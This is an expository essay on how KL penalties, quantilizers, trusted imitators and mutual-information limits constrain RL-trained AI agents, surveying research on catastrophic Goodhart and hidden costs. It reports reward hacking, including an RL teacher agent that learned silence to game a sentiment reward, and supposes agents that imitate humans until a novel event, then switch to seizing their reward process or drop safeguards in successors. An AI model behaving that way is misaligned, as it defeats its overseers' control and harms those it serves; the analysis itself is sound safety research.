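The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF implementations as of 2026. Because the KL divergence is an average, a policy can keep it low even if a few actions have become vastly more likely. A standard inequality shows what a limit on this average implies for hidden costs. For any function $f$ of the actions,

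$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

If the divergence is at most $K$, then setting $f=tc$ gives, for every positive $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\frac{K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tc}]}{t}.$$

The designers now need to know the average of $e^{tc}$ under the base policy, whereas for a quantilizer they needed only the average of $c$. This is a much stronger requirement because rare, very large costs can dominate the exponential average even if they hardly affect the ordinary one.

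A rare event makes the difference concrete. Let $c$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, let $\varepsilon$ be its probability under the base, and choose $t=\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The exponential average is then less than 2, so the event's probability $p$ under the trained policy satisfies

$$p\;\le\;\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

With $K = 5$ nats and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is 5.69/13.82, or about 0.41. The exact maximum, from solving $p\ln(p/\varepsilon)+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}=5$, is also about 0.41. A quantilizer with $q=e^{-5}$ also has a KL divergence of at most 5 nats, but it can make the event at most $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely.

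| Probability under the base | Highest probability with a KL limit of 5 nats | Highest probability with a quantilizer, $q=e^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| One in a million | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.00000015 |
| One in a trillion | 0.20 | 0.00000000015 |

A very safe base policy protects much less under a KL limit than under a cap. Under a cap, making a disaster a thousand times rarer under the base policy also makes its worst-case probability a thousand times smaller. Under a KL limit, reducing the disaster's base probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers its worst-case probability only from 41% to 27%.

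Ordinary optimization can produce policies like this. By the exponential formula, the event reaches a probability of 0.41 if all other actions earn the same proxy reward and the event earns about 13.5/β more. If the event earns less than that, the KL-penalized policy makes it less likely than the worst case in the table.

The two-state example shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. The quantilizer with $q$ = 0.505 is 0.68 nats from the base and chooses $x$ 2% of the time. A KL-penalized policy at the same distance, with β of about 2.4, chooses $x$ 17% of the time. It earns slightly more proxy reward (1.11 against 1.02), and the extra comes from the exploit.

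A limit on the average divergence over prompts is weaker still. A limit of 0.05 nats allows a divergence of 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the policy matches the base policy on the rest, whereas a quantilizer applies its cap to each prompt separately.

The same inequality also limits how much the training can improve the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies it to a model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the base can raise the average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is about $3.2\sigma$ at 5 nats. If the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, a second limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ applies, where $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with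 a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, a law of this form fitted the results closely.

In their largest dataset, $M$ is 300,000. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, the second limit would apply from about 13.3 nats, and further divergence would not raise the ceiling on true reward. Yet at 13.3 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can reach 97%. We can use the amount of preference data to estimate when to stop looking for improvement, but not to show that the permitted divergence is safe.

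### The cap that comes from a bounded reward

A KL penalty does give a likelihood-ratio cap when the proxy reward is bounded and the policy is exactly optimal. At the optimum, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}=\frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The numerator is at most $e^{\beta r_{\max}}$, and $Z(s)$ is at least $e^{\beta r_{\min}}$ because it is an average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base. No action can therefore become more than

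$$e^{\beta(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}$$

times as likely as before, and the expected hidden cost can grow by no more than the same factor. Taylor's argument applies without change. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a β of 2.3 guarantees a factor of at most 10, like a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1.

The cap grows exponentially with β, so it soon becomes useless. In the two-state example, where rewards range from 0 to 2, it is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5. The exploit $x$ has a base probability of 1%, so any cap above 100 allows the policy to choose $x$ every time. After $k$ exact rounds of re-anchoring, the cap relative to the original base is $e^{k\beta(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}$.

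The KL-penalized policy also earns less proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same largest ratio, as Taylor's theorem implies. At β = 1, the KL-penalized policy makes $x$ 3.9 times as likely as the base does and earns 0.78. A quantilizer that allows the same factor earns 1.04, because it never takes the wrong action, which the KL-penalized policy still takes 26% of the time.

During training, a policy that has not reached the optimum may have ratios above the cap on some actions, and the measured KL divergence will not necessarily reveal them. Clipping the reward gives it a known range but makes it a worse proxy if the clipped reward leaves out something important.

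### Heavy-tailed rewards

Without a bound on the reward, the result depends on how often extreme values occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(U>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

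Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It proves that another distribution can have a mean as large as one likes while its KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean, and the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

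Suppose the probability of a reward above $x$ under the base policy is $x^{-3}$, and a new policy raises the chance of a reward above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the probability instead falls like $e^{-x}$, the same increase in average reward requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and choosing a higher threshold does not reduce it.

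A second theorem shows that when the reward has light tails, the average reward can rise only by a finite amount for a given KL limit, and by almost nothing when the limit is near zero. A third extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A model writes its answer one token at a time and receives a reward that depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy over tokens.

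Together, these theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity and whose KL divergence from the base goes to zero, while their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base's. "Catastrophic" here means that training loses any benefit, since the policy stays close to the base on light-tailed measures.

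But the first theorem also applies to a hidden cost. If the cost is heavy-tailed under the base policy, no KL limit above zero bounds its expected value. A quantilizer still incurs at most $1/q$ times the base policy's average cost, which makes this the clearest case in which a cap gives a safety guarantee that a KL limit does not.

The KL-penalized objective has no maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed, because $Z(s)$ is infinite for every positive β. Real language models have a finite number of possible outputs, so their rewards are bounded, but Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

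#### Light tails and independence

The positive result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* has more conditions. If the error $X$ and the true utility $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then true utility becomes arbitrarily high as the KL penalty weakens. The policy weights each answer by $e^{\beta U}=e^{\beta X}e^{\beta V}$. Because $X$ and $V$ are independent under the base policy, the factor $e^{\beta X}$ does not affect the distribution of $V$, so the agent selects for true utility exactly as if the error were absent.

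Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence between error and true quality, and they give an example to show that weaker conditions can fail. Let true quality $V$ follow a standard normal distribution. Scores equal $V$ when it is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range they include normal errors with mean zero and variance 4. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from answers inside that range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push the average true quality above 1 in the limit. They suggest that some form of dependence explains why earlier experiments found true performance falling under heavy optimization even though reward models appear light-tailed.

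*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies a related failure, in which the reward is a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people preferred in the training data. The effect of RLHF depends on how the spurious feature varies with acceptability. In one two-point example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

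Quantilizers can also lose the benefit of optimizing the proxy. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that samples from the base policy only among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does when there are no ties. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. The likelihood-ratio cap still limits hidden costs, but a very small $q$ selects for error without improving average true utility over the base policy.

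#### What the reward models looked like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applied. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and the other was Starling, with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

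Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Because the sequence was so improbable, a policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and the finding concerns two small models from that year. Kwa and colleagues expected that later sources of reward might be heavy-tailed, since many real quantities, including financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

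#### Later work on the tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and gives large likelihood ratios more weight as α increases:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

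The Rényi divergence of order α equals the KL divergence at α = 1 and approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α goes to infinity, so a limit on it ranges from a KL limit to a cap on that ratio. If the base policy gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, a limit of 5 nats lets a new policy raise that probability to at most 0.41 at α = 1, 0.012 at α = 2, and 0.00015 as α goes to infinity. The limit at α = 2 is equivalent to a chi-squared limit.

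For any order $\alpha$ above 1, Zhang and colleagues prove a finite bound on the reward even for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The optimal policy then multiplies the base by $(r-\tau)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ instead of an exponential weight for rewards above a threshold $\tau$, and by zero below it. As $\alpha$ grows, the exponent goes to zero and the factor becomes the same for all actions above the threshold, so the policy approaches a quantilizer. Zhang and colleagues also prove a similar bound for taking the best of $n$ samples.

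They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model and judging its answers with a stronger one. Common open reward models looked roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Higher orders of the Rényi divergence kept the two scores more closely aligned. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but because the tails were artificial, it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary training.

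*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the reward tail is for each prompt and selects answers more cautiously where it is heavy. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so "heavy" means many answers score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues' theorem cannot apply to such rewards, but reward errors near the maximum can still lead to poor selections. The adaptive method outperformed fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference.

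### Insurance against an altered reward

The KL penalty can also be interpreted as protection against errors in the reward. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) prove that maximizing reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts a cost from the reward of each action. The adversary is penalized for each cost by an amount that grows exponentially with the cost and is proportional to the action's base probability. Its best strategy is to impose the largest costs on the actions whose probability the agent has raised the most, until every action is worth the same to the agent.

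Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the adversary's price into a limit. The adversary may reduce the reward by any amounts $\Delta r(s,a)$, some of which can be negative, provided that in each state

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\beta\,\Delta r(s,a)}\le 1.$$

For every change within this limit, the policy earns at least its original reward minus the KL penalty. In a one-step problem, this follows from the inequality used above for rare events, with $f=\beta\,\Delta r$. A larger β lowers the penalty, but the guarantee then covers only smaller errors.

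In the two-state example at β = 1, the worst covered change lowers the reward of $x$ by 1.35 and the reward of the right action by 0.35, and raises the reward of the wrong action by 0.65. All three actions then have a reward of 0.65, which is also the value of the penalized objective.

The insurance does not cover a pure hidden cost. If $\Delta r$ is never negative and is positive for some action that the base takes, the sum above exceeds 1 and the change falls outside the limit. The adversary must add reward somewhere in order to take it away elsewhere. The guarantee can be extended to a hidden cost $c$ by subtracting a further

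$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta c}\big],$$

but this requires the designers to know the same exponential average as before. Even when the adversary adds as much reward as it likes to the other actions, the largest loss covered on an action with base probability $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\beta$. At β = 1, that is 4.6 for the exploit $x$ and 13.8 for an action with a base probability of one in a million. A disaster can easily cost more.

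The protection also depends on how the reference is chosen. In the two-state example, an optimized prior puts all its probability on $x$, so the adversary's constraint reduces to $e^{\beta\,\Delta r(s,x)}\le 1$, which allows no reduction in the reward of $x$. The agent incurs no penalty, but it has no protection against an error in the one reward it relies on.

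## When the base policy only imitates what is trusted

The guarantees for a fixed reference are all relative to the base policy, so they are only as good as that policy. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where the "trusted" distributions for quantilizers come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. They add that accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

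Developers usually start by trusting people, such as experienced employees. Nobody can write down how likely these people are to take each action in every situation, so developers train a model to predict what they do. They may then fine-tune that model on selected examples before using it as the anchor, the model from which the penalty measures departures. "Base policy" can therefore mean the trusted people, the imitator that predicts them, or the anchor. The guarantees hold relative to the anchor, and they extend to the people only if the anchor is close to their behavior in the right sense.

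### Close to the imitator, far from the person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-outcome example that a policy can stay close to a good imitator of the trusted policy and still diverge greatly from the trusted policy itself. In help-desk terms, suppose the staff never delete a customer's account, while an imitator that otherwise matches them does so on 0.5% of tickets. The staff's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the imitator looks almost perfect. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes deletes accounts and they never do.

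The problem is the direction of the divergence that training minimizes, which is the divergence of the people from the model. It heavily penalizes a model that gives a low probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to things they never do. If the remaining divergence is $\varepsilon$, the model can still give those things a total probability of $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is about $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The penalty in reinforcement learning measures the divergence of the policy from the model. Even if both divergences are small, the policy's divergence from the people can be large.

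Likelihood-ratio caps do combine. If the policy makes no action more than 10 times as likely as the imitator does, and the imitator makes none more than 3 times as likely as the people do, then the policy makes none more than 30 times as likely as the people do. However, training a predictor doesn't cap the ratio between the imitator and the people. In the help-desk example that ratio is infinite for deleting accounts, because the staff never do it. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 could delete accounts on 5% of tickets, and one with $q$ = 0.005 could do so on all of them.

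More data helps in familiar situations. After 1,000 tickets without a deletion, a simple Bayesian estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the probability of a deletion on the next ticket at 1 in 1,002. It is much less clear what an imitator should predict about a kind of ticket nobody has seen.

### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and colleagues study this question for an idealized Bayesian imitator based on Solomonoff induction. The imitator assigns a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to every predictive model that a computer program can express, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. It then reweights the models by how well they predicted the data. Its own prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of their predictions. Trusted people choose the first actions, and the agent then continues the same sequence without any resets.

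An event $E$ is a condition on the history, such as "a customer has written in Latin", and it is unprecedented until it first occurs. Suppose that $E$ occurs for the first time, giving the history $h$. Let $U$ be the utility function the agent maximizes, and let $v$ be any value below the best expected utility it could still reach. The theorem states that some policy has an expected utility above $v$ and a total divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, of

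$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;\big[\,d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))\,\big]\ln 2 .$$

The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the proof gives this form. $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The four terms are as follows:

- $K(U)$ is the length of a program for the utility function. It is very short if the utility is just the sum of the rewards.
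- $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognizes the event, so the bound is tightest for simple events.
- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of a program for the target utility multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave the history. The search for a good policy needs this number to know when to stop. Since $v$ is adjustable, we can choose it to make the product a simple number, at some cost in utility.
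- $d$ is a constant for the remaining code, which consists of a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

The proof modifies every model in the mixture. For each program that predicts the people, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then switches to a high-utility policy. If the extra code takes $\Delta$ bits, the modified model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior weight. The two models make identical predictions before $E$, so data from that period cannot change their relative weights. When $E$ occurs, the imitator must therefore give the switch a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that makes the switch for certain has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats.

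If the extra code takes 100 bits, for example, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. With a budget of only 10 nats, the agent can still make the switch about 15% of the time. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 on the whole sequence would be much stricter, as it is for other rare events.

The theorem shows that a high-utility policy is available, but not that it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous when the utility function is imperfect. For instance, an agent might get the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it. Under that assumption, the agent can save its budget by imitating people until something simple and new happens, then switch to a policy that those people would never follow.

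#### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now time step $T$", which is always new when it happens. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe, however long the history is.

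That time step may come long after any real deployment ends, so the proof does not show that a particular agent will encounter a simple new event. As practical evidence, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure would not necessarily help. They also analyse total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's expected utility, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that was impossible under the base.

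### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To look for the same effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without fine-tuning, played the student and was also the base policy for the agent's KL limit. A separate model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words).

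They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

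With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and rewards. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its KL budget trying to keep the conversation silent, but could not do so reliably.

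GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3% of pairs.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a kind of conversation that occurs about once in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they have not measured it in the training data, that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it.

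The experiment supports the idea that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't test whether high-utility policies are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The penalty may also be small because language models tend to continue repetition in their input, whether or not they resemble an ideal Bayesian. Because Mixtral was both the imitator and the anchor, the result covers only the gap between people and the imitator, not the effect of fine-tuning the anchor.

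### Limits per action, per episode and per lifetime

In the silent conversations, a short run of unusual choices changed everything that followed. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence.

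The total also matters when the reference is exactly right. Suppose each conversation has 256 actions, and the trusted base gives some disaster a one-in-a-million probability at every step. The table compares what different limits allow over 1,000 conversations if the agent tries to cause the disaster.

| Limit on divergence from the base | Expected conversations with a disaster, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
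| No departure allowed | 0.26 |
| 0.078 nats per action | 915 |
| 20 nats per conversation | 1,000 |
| 20 nats for all 1,000 conversations | 8 |

The limit of 0.078 nats per action keeps the probability of disaster below 1% at each step, but over 256 steps the probability of at least one disaster is 91%. The limit of 20 nats per conversation allows the same total and lets the agent use it all at once. Forcing one disaster takes only 8.3 nats, so the agent can force one in every conversation. Only the lifetime limit keeps disasters rare, because it does not reset.

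Caps on the likelihood ratio of each action also multiply over a sequence, as when a quantilizer samples each decision separately. Even with a cap of 1.1 per action, a sequence of 256 actions can become about 40 billion times as likely as under the base policy.

A lifetime limit is less reliable when the reference is an imitator that remembers the whole history. The agent can incur a KL penalty once to make the imitator predict a new pattern, then continue that pattern with little further penalty. If the imitator's memory is cleared after each conversation, the agent incurs the initial penalty again each time. The theorem on unprecedented events covers an imitator with unlimited memory and a single unbroken life. Clearing the imitator's memory between tasks would therefore make a lifetime limit more effective, but it would help less with an agent that works on one task for months.

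### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL penalty and change the imitator. Their remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator also keeps a weighted set of models of the trusted person, but doesn't average their predictions. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

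$$\nu_\alpha(a|h)=\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top models}}\nu(a|h).$$

When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

If the true model of the person is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. The same argument works for a likelihood-ratio cap. In the help-desk example, the true model gives deletions zero probability, so the imitator does too. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$.

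The imitator must also ask for help less often over time, or it would be no more useful than the person it imitates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is finite, so asking becomes rare. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of steps, and no client ever quit. In one case at step 1,000, the true probability of a recommendation was 0.22 and the top models' estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

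The guarantee is much weaker than that performance. With a uniform prior over the models, the proven upper limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum cannot exceed the number of steps. The proof also requires one of the models to match the true person exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings. The designers must also choose $\alpha$ by estimating the prior weight of a model they cannot identify.

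No one knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all share the same mistake. To endorse it, they would need a strong argument that the set of models covers every relevant possibility.

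A very cautious reference also makes learning harder. If the top models disagree completely, the reference gives every action zero probability, so any policy that acts has an infinite penalty and the agent needs the option not to act. A milder form of this problem already occurs with ordinary imitators. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested references whose average action earned 60% of the best performance, with the variance fixed at different small values. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and its gradients exploded and training became unstable. Weakening the penalty in response would also remove some of its protection.

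#### Work since 2024

Later work still has the agent ask for help but replaces the imitator and the KL penalty. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make irreversible mistakes. The agent may ask a mentor and apply the answer to similar states. Under standard assumptions from online learning, they prove that both the agent's lost reward and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the time it runs.

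In the 2024 theorem, uncertainty about what follows an unprecedented event let the agent depart from human behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the same uncertainty as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very bad reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, familiar situations look safe. After a simple new event, however, the agent still gives some weight to models in which every later reward is $-L$, because past data cannot rule them out. If this lowers the agent's expected value to −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over.

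They prove that the agent is never the first to trigger an event $E$, provided that a program can check for the event and

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required $L$, and with it their upper limit on the expected number of these safety handovers. The agent still learns to do about as well as its best mentor most of the time. However, it is uncomputable, it treats good and bad novelty alike, and it might build a successor without the safeguard. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar concern about quantilizers, which have no special reason to preserve their own caution in the agents they build.

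### Trusted to avoid which harms?

Cohen and colleagues argue that the people a trusted base policy imitates can make mistakes, as long as they avoid the particular outcomes that the designers want to prevent. Help-desk staff who never delete accounts can be a good reference for avoiding that outcome, even if they are slow, rude or wrong about the product.

This makes the requirement much easier to meet, but "avoid" has to mean something close to "never". If one employee in a thousand would delete an account in some situation, a perfect imitator of the whole staff gives that action a probability of 0.1%. As calculated earlier for rare events, a KL budget of 5 nats could raise this to 80%. Developers could remove such demonstrations, but only for harms they thought of in advance. That gives up part of the appeal of a trusted base, which was supposed to protect against costs that nobody had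 written down.

People may also have avoided a harm only because they lacked the skill or opportunity to cause it, in which case their record gives little evidence about what they would do with an agent's abilities. Similarly, mentors can inherit a situation that an agent's earlier actions created and that they would never have entered themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen list this problem among the questions their guarantee leaves open.

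The requirement also limits what the agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which has the same title as the paper, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argues that reward can generalize further than behaviour, since a person could confidently reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it included some that no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection and describe their aim as performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

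In the discussion, one reader also suggests checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A silent teacher might pass the token-level check, since each further silence is likely once the pattern has begun, but fail the summary check. The summary check would need its own model of what is normal, and the reader notes that someone would have to test whether unusual conversations get improbable summaries.

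## What a limit on mutual information guarantees

A limit on mutual information requires no trusted people and no imitator, because it compares the agent only with its own average behaviour. It can prevent some harms, such as leaks of private information and exploits that work in only a few states, but it leaves the average behaviour unrestricted.

### How far behaviour can vary

A limit on mutual information keeps the policy close, on average, to the marginal action distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, if the mutual information is $I$ nats, the policy's average total variation distance from its marginal is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$. The help-desk program has 0.17 nats of mutual information, so its average distance is at most 0.29. The actual average is 0.225.

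Fano's inequality limits how well an observer can infer the state. Suppose someone sees the action and guesses which of $n$ equally likely states produced it. If the guess is right with probability $p$, then

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{1/n}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-1/n}\;\le\;I(S;A).$$

With eight states, a blind guess is right 12.5% of the time. If the mutual information is at most 0.1 nats, no observer can be right more than 29% of the time.

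Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, extend this inequality from correct guesses to any reward between 0 and 1. They wanted to know how well a robot with a given sensor could ever perform, however good its software. In their version, $p$ becomes the expected reward, and $1/n$ becomes the best reward the robot can get from a fixed action without using its sensor. If one fixed route avoids all the obstacles, a drone can do well even with a very poor depth sensor. Their bound uses the information in the sensor readings, but the same proof works with the information in the actions.

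We can also replace the reward with a hidden cost $c$ between 0 and 1. Let the shuffled cost be the average cost if the agent's actions were kept but assigned to states at random. The inequality holds with the actual expected cost as $p$ and the shuffled cost in place of $1/n$. For example, if the shuffled cost is 1% and the mutual information is 0.05 nats, the actual cost is at most 5.5%.

A limit on mutual information therefore bounds the extra harm an agent can do by matching its actions to the state, but not the shuffled cost, which depends on the agent's own marginal distribution over actions. For example, a program that deletes every customer's account does the same harm after shuffling as before.

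### Private states and hidden goals

Privacy is the most direct use of a limit on mutual information, because the harm comes from the actions depending on the state. *adaPARL* (2023) considers systems that adapt to a person and whose state includes that person's location, activity or mental state. An eavesdropper could infer these from the actions, so the method limits the mutual information between the whole state and the action, with an adjustable trade-off between privacy and usefulness. At zero mutual information, no algorithm can infer anything about the state from a single action.

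In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) protect only the variables that the designers mark as sensitive, such as an employee's health. They limit the mutual information between these variables and each action. Removing the variables from the policy's input would not be enough, because other inputs may be correlated with them, as postal codes are with race. An agent that schedules shifts could satisfy the limit by buying equipment that lets everyone work any shift, because the schedule would then no longer need to depend on anyone's health.

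The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the policy and has unlimited computing power. But it assumes that the adversary sees only one action and none of the state, and wants to know only the current sensitive variables. An adversary who sees a sequence of actions may learn much more. Cundy and Ermon show that the information in the full record of actions and non-sensitive states is an upper bound on what the adversary can learn in all these cases, so designers who expect a stronger adversary can limit that information instead.

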